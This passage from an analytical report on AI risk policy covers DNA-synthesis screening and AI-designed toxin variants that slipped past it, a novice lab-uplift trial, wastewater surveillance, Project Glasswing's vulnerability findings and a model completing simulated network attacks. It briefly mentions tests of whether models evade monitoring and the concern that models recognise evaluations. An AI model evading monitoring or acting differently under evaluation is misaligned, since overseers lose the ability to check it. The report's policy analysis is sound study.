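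A rule could avoid the guesswork about compute by applying to any model that reaches a certain score on tests of, say, hacking or biology. Rather than a limit on loss, Kaplan prefers capability measures like these, outside auditors who work inside the company, and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. But someone has to test a model to know whether the rule applies, so there must still be a way to choose which models to test. The results also come only after the model exists and someone could steal it. Tests may also become less trustworthy if models get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, as Pachocki expects.

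Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third kind of trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, regardless of the size of any one model, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Such a rule would still apply if a company found a more efficient algorithm. It could also cover risks from inference compute and from the software around a model, which a count of training operations leaves out. But it could miss a small company with an unusually good idea. A test based on revenue alone could also miss a start-up that spends billions on research but has no product and earns almost nothing.

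Anthropic (2026) combines the approaches in a June 2026 proposal. It would cover developers whose models take more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The second condition would exempt most small developers, which answers much of Sacks's objection that the low compute threshold would hurt them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments write these rules, but McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The company also concedes that a capability threshold may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

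Of the available triggers, this combination looks the most sensible for large companies. It would still miss an efficient developer with a modest budget, and reviewing the criteria yearly is slow compared with a four-month lag for open models. The laws already in force are too new to show whether they prevent harm. More computing power and better algorithms have clearly made models more capable. So far, regulators have mainly gained the right to receive documents about some of these models.

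A regulator who watches training runs may never notice someone who downloads an open model. In the second half of its proposal, Anthropic addresses this problem by asking governments to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out "wherever the capability originates".

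## AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders

A biological design has to be turned into physical genetic material before it can infect anyone. Most laboratories do this by sending the sequence to a specialist firm that builds the DNA, and the firm can check the order whichever AI model helped to design it. According to *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a report by the think tank IFP, almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and a small number of firms and countries dominate the supply of the complex pieces.

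### How a firm checks an order

DNA is a string built from four chemical letters, called nucleotides. Cells read the parts that encode proteins three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. A supplier compares the ordered string with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the supplier can compare both the DNA letters and the protein they would produce. The second comparison is needed because several triplets can stand for the same amino acid, so two quite different strings can encode an identical protein.

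Most screening software uses the "best match" rule described in *Beyond sequence similarity*. The software searches a large database for the closest relative of the ordered sequence and flags the order if that relative is on the list of sequences of concern.

A flagged order may still be legitimate, since vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers then investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Almost all flags will be false alarms, because harmful orders are so rare. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate that checking a customer's legitimacy costs £0.95 per gene-length order. Even at that price, a firm that skips the check saves money and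 can deliver sooner.

Screening software does well on familiar sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the developers of several tools a test set without the answers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool flagged more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly.

Biologists use AI tools to design enzymes and medicines, but the same tools weaken this kind of check. A protein's function depends largely on the shape it folds into, and quite different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes. A program that looks for similar sequences can therefore miss a redesigned toxin, much as plagiarism software can miss a paraphrase. Some of the design tools are free to download, and compute thresholds can miss specialised biological models.

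### The Microsoft study

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, measured how much the screening missed. The team, from Microsoft and partner organisations that included DNA suppliers, used open-source software to generate roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the DNA sequences encoding the variants through four screening tools.

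The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool caught only about 23% of the variants. The team worked discreetly on a patch for ten months, and the patch then went to DNA suppliers worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*.

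eWeek gives an average detection rate of 72% for the patched tools, while Science News reports that they missed about 3% of variants. The two figures probably cover different sets of variants. The patches targeted variants that the team's software rated as more likely to keep the original function, so the 3% probably refers to the likeliest of these and the 72% to a much wider set. If so, most of the variants that still get through would not work.

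The team predicted the proteins' shapes on a computer but didn't make any of them, so the study doesn't show that any escaping variant would have been harmful. A protein with the right predicted shape can still fail to fold or function. Making thousands of possible toxins to find out would be hard to justify. In a follow-up laboratory study, Wittmann and other researchers instead made redesigned versions of harmless proteins. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the results suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both still work and differ enough to evade the patched software.

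The 2026 paper tests whether the patched tools can still recognise redesigned proteins when an order contains only fragments of them. The researchers cut 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones into about 870,000 overlapping pieces. Two of the four tools worked robustly on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. A third missed many harmful pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though updated versions of both did better.

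At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sequences, and equal error rates on both, a tool scoring 0.5 would be right 75% of the time and a tool scoring 0.8 would be right 90% of the time. So a supplier's choice of tool makes a large difference.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers started from variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when intact. They measured how much detection drops when those variants are cut into pieces, which is an easier test than finding variants the tools had missed. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell screening software or DNA. The data are available only on request because they could help an attacker, so few outsiders can check the numbers.

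### Where more computing power stops helping

For a long sequence, a supplier could use more computing power to predict the protein's shape and compare it with the shapes of known toxins. This should catch some redesigned toxins that a sequence comparison misses. Short pieces contain too little information for this to work, even with faster computers. Fifty nucleotides encode only 16 amino acids, and the shorter a piece is, the more likely it is to appear in some harmless organism too.

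Wittmann and colleagues think a reliable judgement would then need context, such as the rest of the order, other orders and facts about the customer. They add that no tool that uses such context, or that predicts function directly, is ready for use. Context is also hard to assemble when orders go to different companies, because competitors don't normally see each other's customer records.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because of new laboratory techniques for joining short pieces of DNA. They remain optimistic about better screening but concede that it may one day become less robust than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio has championed DNA screening for years, so it had good reason to avoid this admission.

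### Who has to screen

DNA screening began as a voluntary practice. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and follow its common protocol, but Gammack calls this an honour system in which a supplier that skips the check may win the order. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter with scientists asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The rule may still be a good one, but AI companies lose little by supporting it because its costs fall on DNA suppliers.

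On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that replaces a weaker framework from 2024. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. They must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A violation can end a researcher's funding immediately and bar them from federal money for up to five years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

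The reporting rule may be as useful as the screening. A person who kept submitting variants of a toxin to patched software would almost certainly trigger a flag before long. If the supplier only refused the order, that person could try another firm, but reporting the flag to the FBI would allow someone to investigate.

The policy does not cover private laboratories and individuals without federal funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories remain open to misuse. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part in time. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays all three comments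 from the journal *Science*.

Congress could close the funding gap. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis providers to screen orders, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, but neither had become law by mid-November.

Binding rules are rare elsewhere too. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. The UK's 2024 guidance was voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026) writes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread screening without a treaty, because foreign firms that want to sell to American laboratories will have to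 follow them. American rules have less influence on a supplier with plenty of customers at home. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

IFP estimates that roughly 80% of DNA suppliers must screen orders before the risk falls meaningfully. Joshua and colleagues want to pass 80% by 2030, with 90% of providers able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and nine in ten of those recognise a given sequence. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would be stopped 72% of the time, but a buyer who knew which firms don't screen would never be stopped. This is gap exploitation in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Joshua and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures that keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, though this secrecy also makes it harder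 for honest customers and journalists to put pressure on those suppliers.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Screening matters most if AI enables many more people to use the DNA they order. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the last of the core tasks used a type of virus common in gene therapy. Participants got safety training but no protocols or human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers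 switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

The partial results favour AI somewhat. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the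 planned comparison because they chose it after seeing the low completion rates, but it probably gives the best single estimate for mid-2025 models.

The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that required analysing sequences or choosing materials. People with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

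Nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence within the trial's eight weeks, five of them without AI. A determined group would have more time, but it would also have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, whereas the trial supplied both.

AI developers have reported larger effects in written tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people who used it averaged 63% on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that they were necessary. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that much of the advantage seen in written plans disappears in laboratory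 work.

Those assessments are from about the same time as the trial, and models have improved much since. The non-profit SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Joshua and colleagues cite SecureBio's report when they warn that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. SecureBio doesn't sell AI models, so its findings are more independent than a developer's, but they cover only what a model can do on a computer. No published laboratory trial has repeated the novice experiment with 2026 models.

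### Finding an outbreak early

If screening fails, the next chance to detect an attack comes when people start to fall ill. Infected people shed virus into sewage, and laboratories can look for it there or in swabs from patients and travellers. The cheaper method tests a sample for a list of pathogens. Untargeted sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in the sample, so it can in principle find a pathogen that is not on the list, including an engineered one.

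The American National Wastewater Surveillance System mostly uses the cheaper method. In 2025 it covered around 150 million people for about $125 million a year, or less than a dollar per person. It doesn't cover homes with septic tanks or towns that don't take part.

A smaller American programme asks arriving air travellers for nasal swabs. In the winter of 2021–22, using volunteers at only four airports, it found the Omicron variant BA.2 about a week before anyone else reported it in the US, and BA.3 about six weeks before. However, it was testing for variants of a known virus.

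Untargeted sequencing is much less sensitive, because human viruses make up a tiny share of what is in sewage. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing*, combined data from four earlier studies. They estimated that when 1% of a population catches Covid-19 in a week, the virus supplies between $3.8 \times 10^{-10}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ of the fragments, depending on the study. If that share falls in proportion to infections, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments can expect to see this many from the virus:

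| New infections in a week | Most sensitive study | Least sensitive study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 people | 240 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 people | 24 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 people | 2.4 | 0.004 |

The virus would turn up more than 600 times as often in the most sensitive study as in the least sensitive one. The differences probably come mostly from where and how each team collected and prepared its samples, and have nothing to do with computing speed. A chemical step that isolates known respiratory viruses before sequencing cut the estimated yearly cost of a system 24- to 29-fold, but it makes the method less useful against a virus unlike those it targets.

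Computing power matters once the sequencer has read the fragments in the sewage. A program has to compare billions of them with known genomes. It can also look for any sequence whose share keeps growing from week to week, which doesn't require a list of known genomes. This work divides easily between machines. Collecting the sewage, shipping it and sequencing it can still take days, and a growth pattern only appears after several samples.

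If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak at 1 infection per 10,000 people instead of 1 per 100 gives about six and a half more weeks to respond.

### Whether biology favours the attacker

Many biosecurity researchers worry that six weeks wouldn't be enough, because a treatment or vaccine takes much longer to produce than to design. In the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled on the sequence for its vaccine two days later. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the time until American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, so reducing the design time to zero would have made it available only two days sooner.

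Attackers also have slow steps to complete, as the novice trial shows, so a fast design doesn't give them a working weapon. But defenders have to prove more. A vaccine has to be safe and effective enough for billions of healthy people, while an attacker can accept a weapon that works badly or endangers its user. More computing power speeds up design for both sides but doesn't change this difference.

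AI does help the defence to some extent. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, designed proteins can capture a pathogen so that a test can find it, or attach to a virus's surface and block it, and researchers have already made some that bind to the influenza and Covid-19 viruses. But each of these proteins also has to be designed for a particular target, then tested and manufactured.

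The best reply to the pessimists is that some defences don't depend on the agent. DNA screening is one, at least for agents that resemble something on the list or that a future tool can recognise by function. Respirators and clean indoor air go further, since a filter stops an engineered virus as well as a natural one. If each infected person would infect $R$ others and these measures prevent a share $c$ of infections, the new number is

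$$R' = R(1 - c)$$

The outbreak shrinks once $R'$ is below 1. With $R = 3$, transmission must fall by more than two thirds. If respirators halved transmission, and filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps together halved what was left, $R'$ would be 0.75. None of these measures requires identifying the virus.

People take respirators off to eat and sleep, and clean air does little against a disease that spreads through food or insects. 王 reports that Gronvall regards DNA screening as necessary but only one tool among many, and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. In biology, attackers do seem to have an advantage when defenders have to wait for a remedy made for one agent. That advantage is much smaller where broad protection is already in place, which depends on governments and building owners paying for it before they need it. Hospitals that tried to buy respirators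 in the spring of 2020 had to compete with many other buyers.

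## Project Glasswing and the search for software flaws by machine

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find zero-days and write working attacks for them on its own. The company did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could search their own software for flaws before others had similar tools. The project is the closest thing so far to a real trial of the critical period that Pilz and colleagues described, in which a leading developer uses a dangerous capability for defence before it spreads.

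The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also ran the model on open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By late May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects.

The partners mostly search their own code and fix flaws privately, while Anthropic searches other people's code and then has to get them to fix it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly fixes in its own products never appears in Anthropic's public records.

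### From a suspected flaw to a fix

*Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings*, by the software company Red Hat, divides the company's handling of flaws into discovery, triage, remediation and disclosure. Anthropic's open-source work follows much the same order. The model reads the code and produces a candidate, which is a crash or a guess about how someone could misuse the program. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem and rates how serious it is. If the flaw is real, someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report to the maintainers, the people in charge of the project. If they agree, they write and release a fix, which users then have to install.

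One flaw that went through these steps was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an attack that could forge certificates, the digital documents a browser uses to check that it has reached a bank's real website. A visitor to a fake site would have seen nothing wrong. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

Some maintainers ask for every candidate flaw the model finds, and Anthropic sends these to them without the outside check. The reports arrive sooner, but the maintainers have to identify the false ones themselves.

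Anthropic keeps most details secret while maintainers work on fixes, but it publishes a hash of each finding, a short string computed from the text of the report. Changing one word of the report would change the hash, so once the report is public, anyone can check that the company didn't rewrite it. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's totals for anything still secret.

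### What happened to the open-source findings

Anthropic (2026) publishes these totals on a dashboard. The table compares the November figures with two sources from May. The first is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. The second is *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list that week, which copied the dashboard's text.

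| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only candidates the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

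In November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone straight to maintainers without confirmation by the outside firms, so they may include false positives. Only the other 1,862 had gone through those firms, although the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report every flaw it knows to be real.

People had reviewed only one in six of the 37,966 candidates by November. Anthropic prioritises the candidates that look most serious, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample, and the 94.2% rate of real flaws among them may not hold for the rest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that rate also includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach the code.

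Anthropic found that many of its reports described the same bugs as other reports of its own. It removed these duplicates from the totals, so some of the November totals are lower than October's. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, counts 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates by November and 419 that it had withdrawn.

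The model also overstates how serious its findings are. Of the 1,752 candidates it rated high or critical, the reviewers agreed with that rating for 62.4%. The maintainers may be stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

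### Why the counts of fixes disagree

VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, reports that maintainers have fixed only 217 of Anthropic's findings, while Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 for the same date. Garrity takes VulnCheck's number from the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual findings, where the company reveals details only after a finding's disclosure window has closed. The most likely explanation is that many of the newer fixes aren't yet marked in the ledger. Garrity's own research supports this. He has traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws, to Anthropic, which is about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

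The dashboard figure is therefore better, though it may be too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Garrity's finding that only 15 fixes were added between September and November probably also reflects the ledger, whereas the dashboard count rose from 421 to 629.

Even 629 fixes is a small number. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days, but by November that period had passed for the first reports. If all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still be open after more than five months. The true share is uncertain. Duplicate reports and uncounted fixes would make it lower, but some of the 629 fixes must have been for later reports, which would make it higher.

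In the earlier extension of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more search power never starts to favour defenders if half or less of the flaws they find are fixed in time. The share fixed in time in Anthropic's open-source work appears to be below half so far.

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly overloaded, partly because of low-quality AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to fix on average. It sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, or between seven and eight per project. If each report took one maintainer two weeks of work, the average project would need about 15 weeks to fix them all, and many maintainers have other jobs.

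In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and sends them the results without human review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by then. The service removes this bottleneck at Anthropic by leaving review to the maintainers.

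The scanner produced a poor early result on curl, a program for transferring data that runs on a huge number of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from the scanner. He judged that 19 of them, about three quarters, were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed the other six as low severity. This doesn't directly contradict the 94.2% rate, because no firm had checked these reports first, and curl is a single project that many people had already searched thoroughly. But a maintainer who gets unreviewed reports should expect a worse rate.

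### What the partners found

The three best-known figures from Glasswing's partners measure different things. A partner that searches its own code doesn't need to report flaws to another software maker, so the useful numbers are how many findings it confirmed and how many it fixed.

| Figure | What it counts | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000, by 22 May | flaws rated high or critical in about 50 partners' software | no overall share published in the update | no total published in the update |
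| At least 129,000, April to July | flaws of every severity at 33 organisations that answered a survey | all, according to the organisations | part of a combined total of over 9,300 patches |
| 271 in Firefox | flaws that Mozilla found while testing Mythos Preview | all | all, in Firefox 150 |

The figures of 10,000 and 129,000 are not directly comparable, because the earlier one leaves out flaws of low and medium severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that just over 33,000 of the later total were rated high or critical, including some from Anthropic's own scans, so the number of serious flaws had roughly tripled since May.

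Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because so few partners answered. By June it had invited about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The 33 that answered are about a sixth of that total. Multiplying by five or six assumes that the others found about as much. Organisations with good results may have been more willing to answer, in which case the true impact is lower than this estimate.

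Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports 9,300 patches, which would be about 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws, including about 5,500 from Anthropic. One patch can close several flaws, so the share fixed could be higher, but nobody outside the partner organisations can check.

Mozilla's figure is the most convincing of the three, although it is the smallest, because it counts flaws that Mozilla accepted and fixed. It is more than ten times the number that Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Mozilla's staff had also gained practice, so the new model may not account for the whole increase.

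Mozilla could fix so many flaws because it has paid staff who know the code and can decide what to work on. Anthropic reports similar speed among business customers, who used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. For organizations like these, better ways of finding flaws lead fairly quickly to safer software.

### The cost of finding and checking flaws

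Checking a suspected flaw has become very cheap. An editorial in the Times Leader reports that a Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 on average to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each confirmed flaw costs more, because some suspicions turn out to be wrong. If one suspicion in four were right, each confirmed flaw would cost $14.40 to verify, plus the cost of finding the candidates.

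Checking the roughly 31,600 candidates that nobody at the security firms had reviewed by November would cost about $114,000, at $3.60 each. A hundred copies of the tool running in parallel would finish in five days. A tool built for the Linux kernel might do worse on other software, and a machine check is less independent than a human one. But Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for open-source security in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The checks would cost little by comparison, so computing power is clearly not what keeps these flaws open.

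Attackers can check their suspicions just as easily, and they need only one flaw they can exploit. So far they don't seem to have used many of the flaws Anthropic found. Garrity knows of attacks on two of the 442 whose discovery he has traced to the company. The Times Leader cites a similar figure from Google researchers, who found that attackers had used about 0.2% of newly disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026, even though monthly disclosures had roughly doubled.

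Garrity takes the low number of attacks as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number supports the project at least as well, since its purpose was to find and fix flaws before anyone attacked. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because most of Anthropic's findings are still secret, and a flaw that no attacker knows about will have no recorded attacks, however dangerous it is.

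CyberScoop quotes Garrity's conclusion that flaws found by AI are no more likely to be exploited than others. It also notes that the first half of the year was too early to judge, because Glasswing began only in April and similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. Microsoft's July security update covered a record 622 flaws.

### The same model as an attacker

Finding a flaw is only one part of breaking into an organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network to test whether they can do the rest. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines, to take over the network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's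 simulated attacks.

Ten attempts are too few to say much about the improvement. If both versions were equally good, a gap of this size or larger would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The first success matters more, because no earlier model had succeeded.

As with other long tasks, a small gain in reliability per step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 96.3% success rate per step would finish 3 times in 10, and a model with a 98.4% rate would finish 6 times in 10. Real attempts are less strict, because a model can often retry a failed step.

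Attackers can also simply try more often. Five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success with the first version and 99% with the later one. The average cost of a success is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

so doubling the success rate halves the price of a completed attack. If an attempt cost $1,000, the average success would cost about $3,300 with the first version and $1,700 with the later one.

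More inference compute also helps within a single attempt. In tests of earlier models on the same network, the institute found that a tenfold increase in tokens, from 10 million to 100 million, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Using the extra tokens required no special skill from the user. Newer models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026 completed 9.8.

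The simulated network is easier to attack than most real targets in that nobody defends it while the model works and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In a well-monitored company, an attacker who needs five attempts may be caught on the first. The results are therefore better evidence about poorly defended networks, which are common.

### Who benefits if attacks and defence need more inference

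In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that rising inference costs may favour attackers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is more hopeful, arguing that defenders can gain more than attackers if they keep up with the discovery of flaws.

Higher search costs could help attackers. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $10,000. A criminal group could pay that to search one program at a hospital from which it expects a large ransom. The hospital runs hundreds of programs and doesn't know which one the group will choose, so searching them all would cost it millions. Defenders who couldn't afford that would have to rely on weaker searches, while a rich attacker could concentrate its budget on a few valuable targets.

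But a defender can spread the cost of a search over many users, while attackers who work in secret usually each have to pay for their own. If a browser maker with a million users spends $10,000 on a search, it pays one cent per user, and each fix protects everyone who installs it. Higher search costs should therefore favour defenders when software is widely used, and attackers when only one organisation uses it.

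Glasswing's results fit this distinction fairly well. Mozilla is the sort of defender that gains, because it searched once for the benefit of every Firefox user and could fix what it found. A safer Firefox does not fix the flaws in a company's old, custom-built payroll system or the mistakes in its network setup, which the UK institute's test is partly about. Each organisation has to find those for itself.

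On the evidence so far, CSET's condition is the more important of the two points. A check costs a few dollars, so both attackers and defenders can afford the inference needed to find flaws in open-source code. The defenders of that code lack people to judge the reports and write the fixes, and they are not keeping up. The Washington group's worry is more serious for attacks on live networks, where spending more on each attempt gets an attacker further. It would also become more serious if the best models needed far more computing to find the next, better-hidden flaws.

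### How long the head start lasted

Some people doubt there was a head start at all. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and he complained that Anthropic gave too few details for anyone to check. Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but said they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at turning flaws into attacks.

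If Anthropic is right, the partners' lead was mainly in finding the hardest flaws and being able to exploit them. Mozilla's tenfold increase and the UK institute's results support this, but they compare Mythos Preview with only some of its rivals.

Microsoft and OpenAI unveiled similar programmes within about two months, which suggests that Anthropic's lead over other large companies was short, although starting a programme doesn't prove that the model behind it is as good. For open models, the only estimate is the general lag of about four months discussed earlier. If that lag held for hacking, anyone could have downloaded a model like Mythos Preview by about August. At the start of September, Anthropic's dashboard listed more than 26,000 candidate flaws in open-source software, of which 421 had been fixed.

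Others were also searching for software flaws by then. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a system from Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects after two months. Older automated tools mostly look for crashes, but 92% of NOVA's findings were of other kinds, such as a program checking who a user is but not what that user may do. Palo Alto Networks was itself a Glasswing partner, so these results don't show what those outside the project could do. The company also named none of the affected projects, so nobody else can confirm the number.

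It would help to know how often two searchers find the same flaw. Only 85 of NOVA's findings matched anything on the public record. This seems to suggest that there are far more flaws than anyone has found, although the record leaves out those that other companies were still keeping secret. Anthropic's ledger contains clearer cases of overlap. Garrity found 18 flaws in it that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck had earlier noted an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

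By November, Anthropic had decided to publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, for reports sent from 1 January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company's stated reasons are that models now help to write fixes and that it increasingly sees different searchers find the same flaw, so it can no longer assume that its findings will stay private.

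This overlap helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 more days before it publishes a number of reports of serious flaws that have passed their 90-day deadline.

A shorter disclosure deadline puts pressure on maintainers who ignore reports and lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected feature, but it also helps attackers find the flaw. The choice depends on how likely attackers are to find it anyway. If they almost certainly will, secrecy mostly keeps users from learning about the risk. For an obscure flaw in a project with one exhausted volunteer, 30 days could easily do more harm than good. Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard, and it says it will agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before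 it sends a large batch of reports.

### Who was left out

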